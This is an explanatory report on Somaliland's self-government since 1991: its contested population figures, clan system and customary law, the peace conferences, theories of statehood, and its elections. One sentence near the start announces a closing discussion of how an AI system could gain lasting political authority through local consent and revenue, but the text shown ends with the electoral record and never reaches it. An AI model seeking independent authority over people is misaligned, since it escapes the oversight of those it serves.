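# Somaliland: three decades of self-government without recognition or a strong patron

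## What is Somaliland, and what does governing without recognition mean?

Somaliland is a self-governing territory in the Horn of Africa, on the southern shore of the Gulf of Aden. Its leaders declared independence from Somalia on 18 May 1991. For the next 34 years its government issued a currency, kept an army, ran courts and, from 2002, held elections, but no member of the United Nations recognized it as a state. Israel became the first to recognize it on 26 December 2025. Israel was still the only one in November 2026, when its first ambassador presented his credentials in Hargeisa, the capital, according to Africanews' *Israel’s first ambassador presents credentials in Somaliland* (2026).

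Northern Somalia was an unlikely place for a government to form, and Reno (2003), in *Somalia And Survival In The Shadow Of The Global Economy*, calls the outcome "baffling". The region was far from Mogadishu, the capital, mattered less than the south to foreign powers and formal trade, had received a smaller share of the state's institutions, and suffered worse violence in the late 1980s. Yet a government took shape there, while Mogadishu had some forty armed groups in 1991.

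Recognition is a state's formal acceptance that another entity is a state. A de facto state is a body that governs a territory and population, seeks independence and has little or no recognition. The recognised state that claims the territory is called the parent state, which for Somaliland is Somalia. Many de facto states also have a patron, an outside state whose money, arms or troops they need to survive. Russia is Abkhazia's patron, and Turkey is Northern Cyprus's. Somaliland has never had a patron on that scale.

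The report ends with a discussion of what an AI system would need in order to gain lasting authority the same way, through local consent and local revenue. This comes last because the answer depends on which of Somaliland's circumstances made its government's authority last.

### Land and population

Somaliland borders Djibouti to the northwest, Ethiopia to the south and Somalia to the east. The Somaliland Central Statistics Department's *Somaliland in Figures* (2025) gives a coastline of about 850 kilometres and an area of 176,119 square kilometres. The coastal plain gets less than 100 millimetres of rain a year, and summer temperatures there can pass 40 °C. The mountains inland rise to 2,100 metres, and some of the high ground gets more than 500 millimetres of rain. Most of the country is rangeland, and the economy depends mainly on camels, goats and sheep, so a failed rainy season does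 damage quickly.

Somaliland's area is uncertain. The Royal Geographical Society's *Information Sheet* gives it as 137,000 square kilometres. The official figure covers six regions, including Sool and Sanaag in the east, neither of which Somaliland fully controls. In 2023 it lost Las Anod, the main town of Sool, to SSC-Khaatumo, an administration that leaders of the local Dhulbahante clan had founded that February.

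Nobody knows how many people live in Somaliland. The last census with any published results was in 1975, according to the *Population Estimation Survey Report* (2014) from UNFPA, the UN's population fund, and the results of the next one, in 1985–86, were never published. UNFPA's household sample survey put Somaliland's population at 3,508,180 in 2014, and official statisticians have projected forward from that number ever since. The Somaliland Central Statistics Department's *Estimating Somaliland’s Population* (2021) subtracts 8.1 deaths from 37.4 births per thousand people to get annual growth of 2.93%. The department assumed zero net migration because it doubted the only figure it had, a net inflow of 0.3% in 2013. Its projection for 2020 is 4.17 million, and the 2025 yearbook gives 4.8 million. But the president's office announced a population of 6.2 million in April 2024 without giving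 a method, according to Hiiraan Online's *Somaliland population reaches 6.2 million, government reports* (2024).

Figures from UN bodies are not much more consistent. City Population's *Somalia*, a compilation, lists 1.83 million people for 2005, 3.51 million for 2014 and 4.91 million for 2019. These figures imply growth of 7% a year or more in both intervals, over twice what births and deaths can account for. Returning refugees may explain part of the growth, but changes in counting methods probably explain more.

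The most detailed sceptical estimate, 2 to 2.5 million people in 2022, comes from robertk.space's *Population estimates for Somaliland* (2022), a note by an analyst who had travelled through most of the districts for aid organisations. The analyst divided the UN figure for each district by an "exaggeration factor" of between 1.2 and 3, then checked the result against satellite images. The small town of El Afweyn had about 360 houses on 0.83 square kilometres. At eight people to a house, plus an allowance for people in tents, that makes roughly 5,000 per square kilometre of built-up land. The same density gives Hargeisa 350,000 inhabitants, against almost 700,000 in the UN survey. The analyst admits that the factors are personal judgements, and one small town is weak evidence for the density of a capital. The note does explain well why the numbers run high. A lineage that has to state its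 size will inflate it, because its rivals do the same and size brings political weight. Local officials and aid agencies also have budgets to defend. Roland Marchal, a specialist whom the note cites, accepts no more than 1.5 million, which is the lowest figure in circulation and about a quarter of the highest.

### Clans and customary law

Nearly all Somalilanders speak Somali and practise Islam, and their political divisions follow descent. A clan is a group whose members trace their descent through the male line to one ancestor, and it divides into sub-clans in the same way. *A Pocket of Stability* (Forti, 2011), a survey for the South African institute ACCORD, describes layers that run from the household up to five clan families. These are the Darod, Dir, Hawiye, Isaaq and Rahanweyn, three of which matter in Somaliland.

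| Group | Clan family | Main areas in Somaliland |
|---|---|---|
| Isaaq (many sub-clans) | Isaaq | The central regions, including Hargeisa; western Sanaag |
| Dhulbahante | Darod, Harti branch | Eastern Sool; Buhodle district in Togdheer; parts of southern Sanaag |
| Warsangeli | Darod, Harti branch | Eastern Sanaag, around the old port of Las Qorey |
| Gadabuursi | Dir | Awdal, in the west, around Borama |
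| Issa | Dir | Awdal, towards the coast at Zeyla |

The description of the east is based on *Sool* (2025) and *Sanaag*, two country reports from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). The description of Borama and Las Qorey is based on Radio Somaliland's *Demographics of Somaliland*. Both western clans also live in Djibouti and Ethiopia.

Somaliland's claimed border does not follow clan territory. *Conflict in Las Anod and Crisis in Somaliland*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), points out that the Isaaq live mostly in the centre, but Somaliland claims the whole of the former British protectorate, including other clans' land. Puntland, the neighbouring region of Somalia, claims Sool on the basis of clan descent, because most of Puntland's people belong to the Harti branch, as do the Dhulbahante of Sool. No fact about the territory could settle whether a colonial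 border or clan descent is the right basis for a claim.

In daily life the diya-paying group, a much smaller unit, matters more than the clan. Diya is the compensation due for a death or an injury. The group's members share a male ancestor and answer for one another. If one of them kills an outsider, the whole group owes compensation to the victim's group, so every member has a stake in how his cousins behave. The terms come from xeer, which Forti describes as an unwritten contract between two kin groups. Some of these contracts fix exact compensation and others are only mutual understandings. They also govern the sharing of wells and grazing. When a dispute outgrows the existing terms, the men of the groups involved meet in a shir, an assembly that talks until it reaches consensus, which can take an afternoon or months. Women have no formal voice in it, but they keep ties to both their father's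 clan and their son's and use them behind the scenes.

None of this needs a police force, which is its great advantage where there is no state. The drawback is that it depends on the threat of violence, since a group pays to avoid a feud. I.M. Lewis, the anthropologist whom Reno quotes at the start of his study, held that superior military power was the final arbiter between Somali groups.

The old liability can also apply to state officials because of their descent, even when they are acting for the government. EUAA reports that in August 2024 a Dhulbahante militiaman resisted arrest in Ceerigaabo, the capital of Sanaag, and wounded two policemen before he died in the exchange of fire. The next day a Dhulbahante sub-clan fought the officers' sub-clan, the Habar Yunis of the Isaaq, in a nearby village, and at least nine people died. Isaaq sub-clans also fight each other. The Habar Yunis and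 the Habar Je'lo have clashed on and off since 2015 over pasture and water around El Afweyn.

Xeer can itself cause conflict. In December 2025 a plan to celebrate the Issa's customary code in Zeyla set off protests in Borama, where the Gadabuursi linked the event to territorial disputes. Security forces and protesters clashed, and EUAA's *Awdal* lists reports of between 10 and 20 deaths.

### From protectorate to civil war

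Britain made treaties of protection with the northern clans from 1884, mainly because its colony at Aden, across the water, needed meat. It spent very little on the protectorate, whose entire budget for 1947 was £213,139, according to Forti. British officials took clan headmen into the administration as go-betweens and let herders settle most quarrels in their own way, with Islamic and customary law alongside the secular courts. Italy had larger plans for its colony in the south. It laid out banana and sugar plantations, confiscated the best land, conscripted villagers to work it and reduced the power of the elders.

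The British protectorate became independent on 26 June 1960. The Italian-administered territory followed on 1 July, and the two united as the Somali Republic. Somaliland later based its legal case for recognition on those five days of separate statehood.

The union began badly. The northern parliament passed an Act of Union and sent it south, but southern legislators passed a substantially different one without consulting the northerners. Southerners took the posts of president, prime minister, foreign minister and interior minister, along with 90 of the 123 seats in the National Assembly. Mohamed Ibrahim Egal, who had led the north during its five days of independence, became defence minister. More than 60% of northern voters rejected the constitution in the 1961 referendum, and that December a group of British-trained northern officers tried and failed to break up the union by force.

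Siad Barre, an army general, seized power in 1969. In 1977 he invaded Ethiopia to take the Ogaden, a mostly Somali region, and by 1978 he had lost the war. His government then grew harsher towards the Isaaq, and in 1981 exiles, most of them Isaaq, founded the Somali National Movement (SNM), which fought him from bases in Ethiopia. When Barre and Ethiopia made peace in the spring of 1988, the SNM stood to lose those bases. At the end of May its fighters attacked Burao and then Hargeisa, the two main towns of the north. The army replied with artillery and air raids that left both towns in ruins, and hundreds of thousands of people fled to Ethiopia.

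Reno, citing the human rights organisation Africa Watch, writes that the regime killed 50,000 people in the north. Jhazbhay, a South African scholar of the SNM, calls what happened in Hargeisa a genocide. DIIS observes that the same charge is central to how Somalilanders account for their independence. It also helps explain why independence has meant less to clans that did not suffer those attacks.

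Barre fled Mogadishu in January 1991. No single group had won in the south, but the SNM had won in the north, and in May a congress at Burao declared Somaliland independent.

### What makes a state

Lawyers usually begin with the Montevideo Convention, a treaty that American governments signed in 1933. It lists four criteria for a state:

- a permanent population
- a defined territory
- a government
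- the capacity to enter into relations with other states

Somaliland's strongest claim to statehood is its government. It has a president, a parliament and courts, and by its own count it had 27,842 civil servants in 2024. The population criterion requires a settled community but sets no minimum, so the dispute over whether Somaliland has two million people or six does not affect its claim. The territory criterion is harder to meet because, although Somaliland's claimed border is precise enough, a rival administration has governed part of the land inside it since 2023. This does not necessarily rule out statehood, since many recognised states, including Somalia, do not control all of their territory either. As for foreign relations, Somaliland had liaison offices in the United States, the United Kingdom, Italy and Ethiopia by 2011, but according to Forti none had formal diplomatic status.

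Whether an entity that meets the criteria is a state depends on what recognition does. On the declarative theory, it is already a state, and recognition only acknowledges the fact. Article 3 of the convention reflects this theory by making a state's political existence independent of recognition by others. On the constitutive theory, recognition creates the state, so an entity that nobody has recognised has no standing as a state in international law, however well it governs.

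Somaliland is a difficult case for both theories. If recognition creates states, then since December 2025 Somaliland has been a state for Israel and a region of Somalia for nearly everyone else, and there is no agreed number of further recognitions that would settle the matter. If recognition only acknowledges states that already exist, it is odd that lacking it has such serious consequences. A defender of the declarative theory can reply that these consequences come from other governments' policies and don't change Somaliland's legal status. That reply is fair in theory but of little practical use to Somaliland's government.

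Without recognition, Somaliland cannot borrow from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, which lend to their members and admit only states. Most multilateral treaties and UN agencies are also open only to states, so Somaliland has no vote on the aviation, postal or telecommunications rules it must follow. Few countries accept its passport, and its statistics department's phone number begins with +252, Somalia's country code. Commercial insurance is hard to get because insurers tend to treat a ship in port or a factory in Hargeisa as a Somali risk, and they charge accordingly or refuse cover.

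Reno noticed that the lack of recognition also made Somaliland's authorities depend on local businesses. Recognition would have given them access to the ordinary instruments of international commerce and more power to regulate their own economy. Without it, they had to hire businesses with roots in the clans to provide services that a state normally provides, and they had to stay on good terms with the owners.

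## How did the fighting end between 1991 and 1997?

Somalilanders fought two civil wars with one another after independence in May 1991. The 1992 war, mainly over the port of Berbera, killed an estimated 2,500 people that year, according to IPTI's *Women in Peace and Transition Processes. Somaliland (1993)*. The second began in November 1994 in a struggle over Hargeisa airport and went on until 1996. Popular accounts often leave these wars out. The Brenthurst Foundation's *Somaliland's Lessons in Peace for Africa*, for instance, describes five large meetings that Somalilanders ran and paid for themselves, and treats the one at Borama in 1993, a year and a half before the second war, as the last.

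In both wars, Isaaq clans that had fought Siad Barre together in the SNM fought each other. The Habar Awal have two main branches, the Sa'ad Musa and the Issa Musa of Berbera (who are not the Issa of Awdal). The Habar Je'lo live further east. The Habar Yunis and the Idagalle share an ancestor and often act together as the Garhajis.

The fullest record of the peacemaking is *Peace in Somaliland* (Ali, Mohammed and Walls, 2008), which is based largely on interviews with participants. It records 39 peace meetings between February 1990 and February 1997, 34 of them about local disputes. The table shows the three meetings where delegates decided how to govern the territory, and the Sheikh meeting, which ended the 1992 war. The Guurti is the council of clan elders.

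| Conference | Dates | Who called it | Who took part | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burao | 27 April to 4 June 1991 | The SNM, with clan elders | Elders of the main northern clans; 79 members of the SNM's Central Committee | Local people, partly in sheep and camels; Somalilanders abroad, in cash |
| Sheikh | 23 October to 8 November 1992 | Gadabuursi mediators, with the agreement of both sides | Delegations from the main northern clans | Somalilanders, with women prominent in the fundraising |
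| Borama | Early 1993 to May 1993 | The Guurti | 150 voting delegates; about 500 people in all | Mostly Somalilanders, with some foreign money |
| Hargeisa | October 1996 to February 1997 | The Guurti, with the government organising | 315 delegates, 150 of them members of parliament | The government |

### Burao and the declaration of independence

The SNM and the clans that had sided with Barre began making peace before his regime fell. In early 1990 Garaad Abdiqani, the leading traditional chief of the Dhulbahante, opened talks with Isaaq clans about looted livestock and shared pasture. He visited the SNM's headquarters that September, and its leaders agreed not to blame any clan for the regime's crimes, though individuals would still answer for their own. In the west, SNM units chased a retreating army division into Gadabuursi country in January 1991, shelled the town of Dilla and captured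 Borama. They left Borama after a day so talks could start. In February all the main clans met at Berbera and confirmed a general ceasefire. The SNM had tried and executed some captured officers for war crimes, but it let most of its prisoners go home.

The elders in these talks already had some experience as a political body. *Seizing the Moment* (Omaar, 2010) traces the Guurti to the refugee camps in Ethiopia, where the SNM set it up after losing Ethiopian aid in 1988. Groups of elders had always met to settle disputes, but this one had an executive and a secretary. It recruited fighters, told refugees to give up part of their food rations and settled quarrels inside the SNM.

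The elders at Burao met first and recommended that the north "proceed separately" from the south, but the decision belonged to the SNM's Central Committee. Most SNM leaders did not want full independence, which had never been SNM policy, and some thought the economy was too weak to survive rejection by other countries.

Events in Mogadishu undercut them. In January Ali Mahdi, a faction leader there, had announced a government for all of Somalia without consulting the SNM. On 15 May Radio Mogadishu reported that SNM leaders would attend a meeting in Cairo, though they had refused. The crowd outside the hall, many of them armed, demanded independence, and the committee gave way. It also made the elders' wording more precise, stating that the north would return to the legal status it had held on 26 June 1960. The SNM's chairman, Abdirahman Ahmed Ali "Tuur", read out the declaration on 18 May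 and became president for two years.

The other clans' consent to independence seems to have been real, but they gave it when they had few alternatives. Ali and colleagues record Dhulbahante and Warsangeli delegates who say that they wanted independence too. One adds that Mogadishu had become very dangerous for Darod people, so his clan did not expect to go back there. The SNM also held the main towns, and Ridout (2011), in *Building Peace and the State in Somalia*, argues that its strength persuaded potential opponents that resistance was futile. A Warsangeli delegate told the gathering that his clan had gone along with every Isaaq decision since the nineteenth century, including the union of 1960, and would go along with this one. The delegates roared with laughter when he added that the Warsangeli would not follow if the Isaaq ever changed their minds and rejoined Somalia.

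### The war over Berbera port

The SNM fell apart after it won. Many veterans went home, and others joined clan militias or became *deydey*, armed bandits who robbed travellers and aid convoys. One former fighter told Omaar that he and his comrades had no aim, no settled home and no wish to give up their guns. Tuur's government did little about banks, courts or schools. When it tried to merge the militias into a national army, other clans suspected that the plan was meant to strengthen Tuur's own clan, the Habar Yunis. Tuur made matters worse by dismissing several Habar Je'lo members of his government.

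Fighting broke out at Burao in January 1992 between Habar Yunis and Habar Je'lo militias. The militias fired on civilians from both sides who had come out to protest against the prospect of war. Five days of shelling followed, which destroyed the maternity wing of the town's hospital. Elders from the Dhulbahante, the Gadabuursi and the Guurti stopped the fighting, but the dispute moved to the coast.

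Berbera's port duties were the government's main income. An Issa Musa commander, Abdullahi "Degaweine", tried to bring the port under his clan's control. Tuur ordered Sa'ad Musa troops to keep him out, but they refused to fight fellow members of the Habar Awal. So Tuur sent Habar Yunis troops, which looked to the Habar Awal like an invasion by another clan. Degaweine withdrew at first, but in August the murder of a Habar Yunis chief in a dispute within that clan weakened his opponents. He then seized the town and drove the government's forces much of the way back to Hargeisa. Six ministers resigned. By September the government had lost its revenue and was losing control of the capital.

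The two sides were fighting over customs money and whether Tuur should stay in office, and many people did not support the militias that claimed to fight for them. Ali and colleagues therefore warn against reading the conflict as simply a war between clans. However, the rivals relied on clan loyalty to raise troops, and later on clan elders to end the fighting.

### How the Sheikh settlement worked

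Negotiations began with a committee called Kulanka ("the meeting"), which had about fifteen members from each side. It agreed that the government should control Berbera's port, airport and fuel depots. Issa Musa leaders rejected the deal because it applied only to them, while the Idagalle, who were allied with the Issa Musa's Habar Yunis enemies, would keep Hargeisa airport.

A group of Gadabuursi elders then took over the mediation. They were not Isaaq, so they had no side in the quarrel, and they had not played this role since the 1950s. They went to Berbera, listened to the Issa Musa, and proposed changing the terms so that every clan would hand over its public facilities. The terms would now also cover Hargeisa airport and the port of Zeyla, as well as Berbera. Both sides accepted.

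Deaths were harder to settle, because customary law required compensation for each one. The mediators proposed to waive it, arguing that the losses were too great to calculate. The Issa Musa refused at first, partly because they felt that the Habar Yunis had not admitted their share in starting the war. Each clan then held its own talks, the Issa Musa in Berbera and the Habar Yunis in Burao. After several days the Issa Musa gave up their claims for deaths and destroyed property. Both sides agreed to return captured houses and vehicles that had survived.

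The conference at Sheikh, a town in the hills between Berbera and Burao, nearly failed before it started because the Habar Yunis decided not to attend. A delegation spent five days trying to change their minds and was about to leave when some Habar Je'lo asked to try. They persuaded the Habar Yunis to come, even though the Habar Je'lo militia had fought them in Burao nine months earlier.

At Sheikh the clans agreed to exchange prisoners, clear armed men from the roads and send the militias back to designated places in their own areas. They also adopted about 19 general principles. The most important was an old saying that roughly means "either you have your land or you have your people". It made each clan answerable for crimes on its territory, whoever was responsible. This was the main means of enforcement, since there was no effective national police force. A clan that wanted others to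 respect its claim to an area had to control the gunmen there.

Persistence by women activists and mediators also helped. Shukri Harir Ismail, an activist, recalled that when the organisers shut her women's group out of a meeting, probably this one, the women put microphones in the hall and listened through loudspeakers outside. They told the delegates that they would try to keep them there until the main issues were settled. Afterwards a Habar Yunis man with a grievance against his own clan seized the prisoners whom the Issa Musa were sending to Burao for exchange. The Gadabuursi mediators refused to leave Burao until his clan had persuaded him to release them and the exchange had taken place.

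The handover of public facilities went less well. Two years later the government's attempt to take Hargeisa airport set off the next war.

### Borama and the election of Egal

Tuur's two-year term was due to end in May 1993. The SNM's Central Committee was supposed to arrange the transfer to civilian rule, but it could no longer gather enough members to meet. In November 1992 Tuur and the committee's chairman asked the elders to find a solution. The Guurti, now enlarged to represent all the main northern clans, took over the committee's role and called a conference at Borama, the Gadabuursi's main town.

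Many of Tuur's supporters opposed the conference, fearing that it would remove him. It was due to open in January. According to an account quoted in Phillips's *Political Settlements and State Formation* (2013), the elders declared it open on 24 February with almost nothing ready, then filled the first week with Koran recitation while they made arrangements. Delegates travelling from Hargeisa had to pay their way through ten or more roadblocks. The claim that Somalilanders paid for everything is nearly true. Phillips puts foreign donations at around $100,000, while Ali and colleagues list about $70,000 from the Life and Peace Institute alone, plus $50,000 that one participant remembers from Norway. One presidential candidate also gave a substantial sum.

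The organisers gave each clan a fixed share of the 150 votes. After the Issa and Warsangeli complained about their shares, Isaaq clans gave up five seats to them, which left the Isaaq with 90, the Harti clans with 34, and the Gadabuursi and Issa with 26. Seventeen women attended as a recognised delegation. Delegates did most of the bargaining outside the hall, in evening debates and over qat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant. If they had not agreed by the time of a formal session, the chairman might pretend to be ill to give them longer. The elder Abdi Waraabe objected that "voting is fighting" when someone proposed putting a difficult question to the vote.

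The conference produced a Peace Charter and a National Charter. Under the Peace Charter, which extended the Sheikh principles, each community would disband its militia, deal with its own bandits and set up a police force that would later join a national one. Militia weapons would become government property. The National Charter created a system of government with an executive president and two chambers of 75 members each, one of them the Guurti.

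The Gadabuursi and the Dhulbahante opposed a strong president and wanted a powerful prime minister instead. Tuur's supporters wanted a strong president because they expected him to hold the office. His opponents in Calan Cas ("red flag"), a faction of officers from several clans, also wanted one because they expected to replace him. The Gadabuursi, as hosts, broke the deadlock by agreeing to a strong president in return for support for their candidate for vice president, Abdirahman Aw Ali.

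Mohamed Ibrahim Egal, the north's leader in 1960, was not an obvious candidate for president. He had been Somalia's prime minister when Barre seized power in 1969, but he had not built the SNM. Witnesses disagree about whether he came to Borama on his own initiative or because Calan Cas invited him. He belonged to the Habar Awal, and the Habar Je'lo had already agreed that it was that clan's turn to hold the presidency. The Harti and the Gadabuursi also backed him, so he could count on blocs that held 74 of the 150 votes before the Habar Awal cast any, and he won with 99. He then needed Calan Cas and other military leaders to get him safely to Hargeisa.

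### From militias to an army

An earlier attempt to disarm the militias had helped start the 1992 war, but Egal succeeded in disarming them in 1993. At Burao the SNM had promised its fighters priority for government jobs, but the government had almost no money to pay them. According to Omaar, a lawyer in Hargeisa built a police force in 1992 from 350 members of the SNM veterans' association, who worked without pay but got a free lunch.

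After Borama, about 6,000 militiamen gave up their weapons and went to a camp at Mandheera to train for the army and police. Aw Ali, the new vice president, estimated that militias in about 70% of the country disarmed voluntarily. He was not a neutral judge, and even by his estimate, militias in a large part of Somaliland did not. According to Phillips, the national army had around 5,000 members by 1995, most of them former militiamen.

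Ali and colleagues find several causes: people were tired of war, merchants wanted safe roads, and the government promised work. The order of events probably mattered as well. Tuur had asked the clans to hand him their fighters when they distrusted him and had not settled their quarrels. Egal asked after the clans had settled many of those quarrels and chosen him as president, though the clans that had not wanted him were slower to cooperate.

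### The war over Hargeisa airport

The Garhajis left Borama without the presidency and, in their view, with too few posts to make up for it. In July 1993 the Habar Yunis held a clan conference in Burao and announced that they would no longer cooperate with Egal. Another conference the next year declared his government illegitimate. Tuur then led a delegation to Mogadishu and publicly supported a united Somalia. The Idagalle did not endorse these declarations, but the airport was in their part of Hargeisa.

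Fighting began in Hargeisa in November 1994 and spread to Burao in March 1995. Large parts of both towns' populations fled. Ali and colleagues say the fighting started when the government tried to enforce the Sheikh and Borama agreements by taking over the airport. Phillips says Idagalle men made the first move when they began agitating for control of the airport and its revenue, much as the Habar Awal had done at Berbera. Both accounts can be true, but they divide the blame differently.

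This time the elders could not stop the fighting. Garhajis elders negotiated in good faith, but their own militias ignored them. The Guurti had also lost its neutrality. According to a United Nations analysis, the elders who had installed Egal at Borama now sat in his government's council, so the opposition assumed they were loyal to him. The Guurti's peace conference at Hartisheikh in July 1995 failed, as did the government's own missions, according to the UN's Emergencies Unit for Ethiopia. The unit also described the opposition as hopelessly divided. Without united support even from the Garhajis, the rebels could not threaten the government, but they also had nobody who could make peace for all of them.

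Smaller talks in the east led to the end of the conflict. At Duruqsi in July 1996 the two sides ended the fighting in Burao and set up a shared administration for the surrounding Togdheer region. In September the Habar Je'lo invited the Habar Yunis to Beer, where they exchanged prisoners and agreed to send a joint delegation to the national conference that the Guurti had announced for October. They went with strong reservations, because they wanted local reconciliation to finish before anyone discussed a constitution.

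The Hargeisa conference raised the Habar Yunis's share of the seats and gave small minority groups delegates for the first time. It replaced the National Charter with a provisional constitution, which provided for political parties and required a referendum. Delegates re-elected Egal to a five-year term.

### Elders or Egal?

Omaar describes the process as a "pyramid of peace" that elders and citizens built from below, and Ridout likewise stresses the move from small local meetings to large conferences. The best evidence for this view comes from Sanaag, where no president appears to have played a part. Clans there held fifteen smaller meetings from December 1990 onwards, usually between two clans, to agree on ceasefires, trade and grazing. They then held a joint conference in Ceerigaabo from August to November 1993. They had no national funding and kept national politics off the agenda. Under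 the charter they signed, clans had to share their pasture when the rain fell mostly on one clan's land. Elders could fine a community that broke the peace, and the family of a man killed on a raid could claim no compensation.

The from-below account has two weaknesses. Much of it depends on what elders and SNM veterans remembered more than a decade later, and Ali and colleagues report disagreement about when, where and even whether some of the meetings took place. It also fits 1992 and 1993 much better than 1995, when the elders tried to end the fighting and failed.

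The rival view gives Egal more of both the credit and the blame. Phillips argues that he consolidated peace with money from a few merchants, whom he repaid with very profitable deals, and that he later wanted to sideline his rivals in the Guurti. Egal certainly benefited from the war years, since parliament extended his term by eighteen months when it ran out during the fighting. No party had been strong enough to control the outcome at Borama, but at Hargeisa Egal's government paid for the conference and nearly half the delegates already sat in parliament. The Peace Committee for Somaliland, a group of mediators from the diaspora, complained at the time that he was using public resources against the other candidates. Its members had reason to resent him. His foreign minister had criticised their plan in November 1995. Egal then held a reception for them and his government gave them $5,000,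 but two days before their concluding conference was due to open in 1996, he told them to stop and leave the matter to the government.

This evidence shows that Egal took advantage of the war, but not that he wanted it or dragged it out. The clans had agreed at Sheikh that the government should have the airport, and the Peace Committee was running out of money when he told it to stop. Ali and colleagues offer a less sinister explanation for his changes of mind, which is that his government did not know how to deal with outside mediators. He also could not have settled the war at the Hargeisa conference alone, because Garhajis leaders had said they would boycott it and changed their minds only after the Habar Je'lo had invited the Habar Yunis to Beer.

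## How do clans share power, and do elections change who holds it?

The peace conferences gave each clan a fixed share of public office, and ordinary voters had no part in the division. Between 2001 and 2005, direct elections replaced most of that system. Voters have since removed two sitting presidents, in 2010 and 2024, and have twice given the opposition control of the lower house of parliament. They have never voted for the upper house, the Guurti, which can extend the terms of elected officials.

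### Seats by clan, 1993 to 2002

Somalilanders call the arrangement made at Borama the *beel* system, after a word for a clan or community. Each clan had a set number of the 75 seats in each chamber of parliament, and its elders chose who filled them. Clan delegates at a national conference chose the president, who then divided the ministries among the clans. The Hargeisa conference of 1996–97 enlarged both chambers to 82 seats, partly to bring in clans that had just been at war with the government. Both chambers are still that size today.

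A clan that lost the presidency kept its seats, so it had less reason to fight over the result, which was important when there were so many militias. But without a recent census, nobody could check whether the clans' shares matched their populations, and any change meant taking seats from a clan that had already accepted a settlement. Members of parliament answered to the elders who had named them, and citizens who disliked the government had to wait for the next conference.

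Arguments about how to divide seats continued after the quotas. Voters now elect the lower house by region, and in 2021 those in the region around Hargeisa cast about 13,000 votes per seat, while those in Sool cast about 5,000. Low participation in the east explains some of that gap. Some regions were already pressing for a new division of seats in 2019, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Somaliland’s fragile democracy faces more election delays*.

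### The 2001 constitution and the three-party rule

On 31 May 2001 about 97% of voters approved a new constitution, though much of the east did not take part. Its first article declares Somaliland independent, and the De Facto States Research Unit's *The System Worked* notes that people widely saw the referendum as a vote on independence. Anyone who wanted independence but disliked the proposed institutions could not say so on the ballot.

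Under the constitution, voters elect the president, the lower house and the local councils to five-year terms. Members of the Guurti serve six years. Article 9 allows only three political parties, and only those parties may put up candidates for president or parliament. The drafters set this limit so that clans would have to combine instead of each forming its own party.

Party licences last ten years. New groups, which the law calls political associations, register and then compete against the existing parties for the licences. To register, a group needs 1,000 endorsements from each of Somaliland's six regions, according to Global Voices' *Somaliland election delay stalemate has led to an unprecedented political crisis* (2023), and nine associations had met the conditions by September 2023. At first the groups and parties competed in local council elections, where a group had to win at least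 20% of the vote in four of the six regions. The three best performers get the licences and the rest must dissolve.

The rule has produced coalitions of clans but has done little to weaken voters' loyalty to their own clans. Each party corresponds to one Isaaq sub-clan or a group of them, according to Crisis Group's *Overcoming Somaliland’s Worsening Political Crisis* (2022). District results from the 2024 presidential election fit that description, with one candidate taking 84% in Gabiley, west of Hargeisa, and his opponent taking 97% in Odweyne, to the southeast. No sub-clan is large enough to win the presidency alone, so politicians have to bargain for allies before the vote, much as they did outside the hall at Borama.

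Established parties can still lose their licences. UDUB, the governing party until 2010, collapsed in the 2012 contest, and Waddani took its place. In 2024 UCID, one of the original three parties, won 1.58% of the vote and lost its licence to a new group called KAAH. The three winners that year together won about 71%, so about 29% of voters had backed groups that could not contest parliament.

### An upper house that nobody elects

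Article 58(1) of the constitution requires members of the Guurti to be "elected in a manner to be determined by law", but parliament has never passed such a law. The chamber's membership dates from 1997, and when a member dies his seat usually passes to a son or nephew. The Guurti has extended its own term nine times, according to Somaliland Chronicle's *Is Somaliland a Democracy?* (2026). Saleban Mohamoud Aden, its speaker from 2004, resigned in July 2026 at the age of 92. Horn Diplomat's *Somaliland House of Elders Elects New Speaker After Saleban Steps Down* reports that the members chose his successor the same day.

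The Guurti reviews bills from the lower house and mediates disputes, but its power to extend terms of office matters most here. Article 42(3) lets it extend the lower house's term when an election cannot take place on time, and Article 83(5) lets it extend the president's term when security conditions prevent a vote. In practice the electoral commission states how much time it needs, the president passes the request on, and the Guurti picks a length. As Somaliland Chronicle points out, neither article ties the length of the extension to the size of the problem. The commission asked for 12 months in 2015 and 9 in 2022, but the Guurti granted 24 both times.

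A president who objects to the decision cannot veto it, but he can refer it to the Constitutional Court. He has 21 days to publish it, and if he does nothing it becomes law anyway. The Guurti also has a conflict of interest, because its term ends a year after the lower house's and any extension it gives the lower house postpones its own replacement.

### The electoral record

Geeska's *Another term extension* (2026) notes that observers have generally praised Somaliland's elections as orderly. Turnout is unknown for the early votes and for 2012 because no voter register was in use.

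| Vote | Due | Held | Turnout | Result | Observers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional referendum | First of its kind | 31 May 2001 | Unknown | About 97% in favour | Broadly fair |
| Local councils and party licences | First of its kind | 15 December 2002 | Unknown | UDUB, Kulmiye and UCID licensed | Peaceful and orderly |
| President | Early 2002 | 14 April 2003 | Unknown (488,543 votes) | Riyale (UDUB) by 80 votes | Largely orderly |
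| Lower house | 2002 | 29 September 2005 | Unknown | UDUB 33 seats, Kulmiye 28, UCID 21 | Broadly free and fair |
| President | 2008 | 26 June 2010 | About 50% | Silanyo (Kulmiye) 50%, Riyale 33% | Free and fair |
| Local councils and party licences | 2007 | 28 November 2012 | Unknown | Kulmiye, UCID and Waddani licensed | Peaceful, but with multiple voting |
| President | June 2015 | 13 November 2017 | About 79% | Bihi (Kulmiye) 55%, Irro (Waddani) 41% | Irregularities too few to change the result |
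| Lower house and local councils | 2010 and 2017 | 31 May 2021 | About 65% | Lower house: Waddani 31 seats, Kulmiye 30, UCID 21 | Largely peaceful and well organised |
| President and party licences | Late 2022 | 13 November 2024 | 52–55% | Irro (Waddani) 64%, Bihi 35%; Waddani, KAAH and Kulmiye licensed | Calm and credible, with apparent underage voting and poor ballot secrecy |

Every presidential election has been held late. The presidential term is five years, but the four elections have been seven years apart on average. Members of the lower house elected to five-year terms in 2005 served for sixteen years, until 2021. Local councils have served for nine and a half years on average.

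Some of the delay comes from how the commission registers voters. It has rebuilt the register before each recent election by scanning people's irises, which takes months of fieldwork in all six regions and causes new disputes each time. The combined elections of 2021 cost $21.8 million, or about $20 per registered voter, which Somaliland Chronicle compares with an average of $4.50 in sub-Saharan Africa. The scans help prevent the multiple voting seen in 2012, but a permanent register with regular updates would too.

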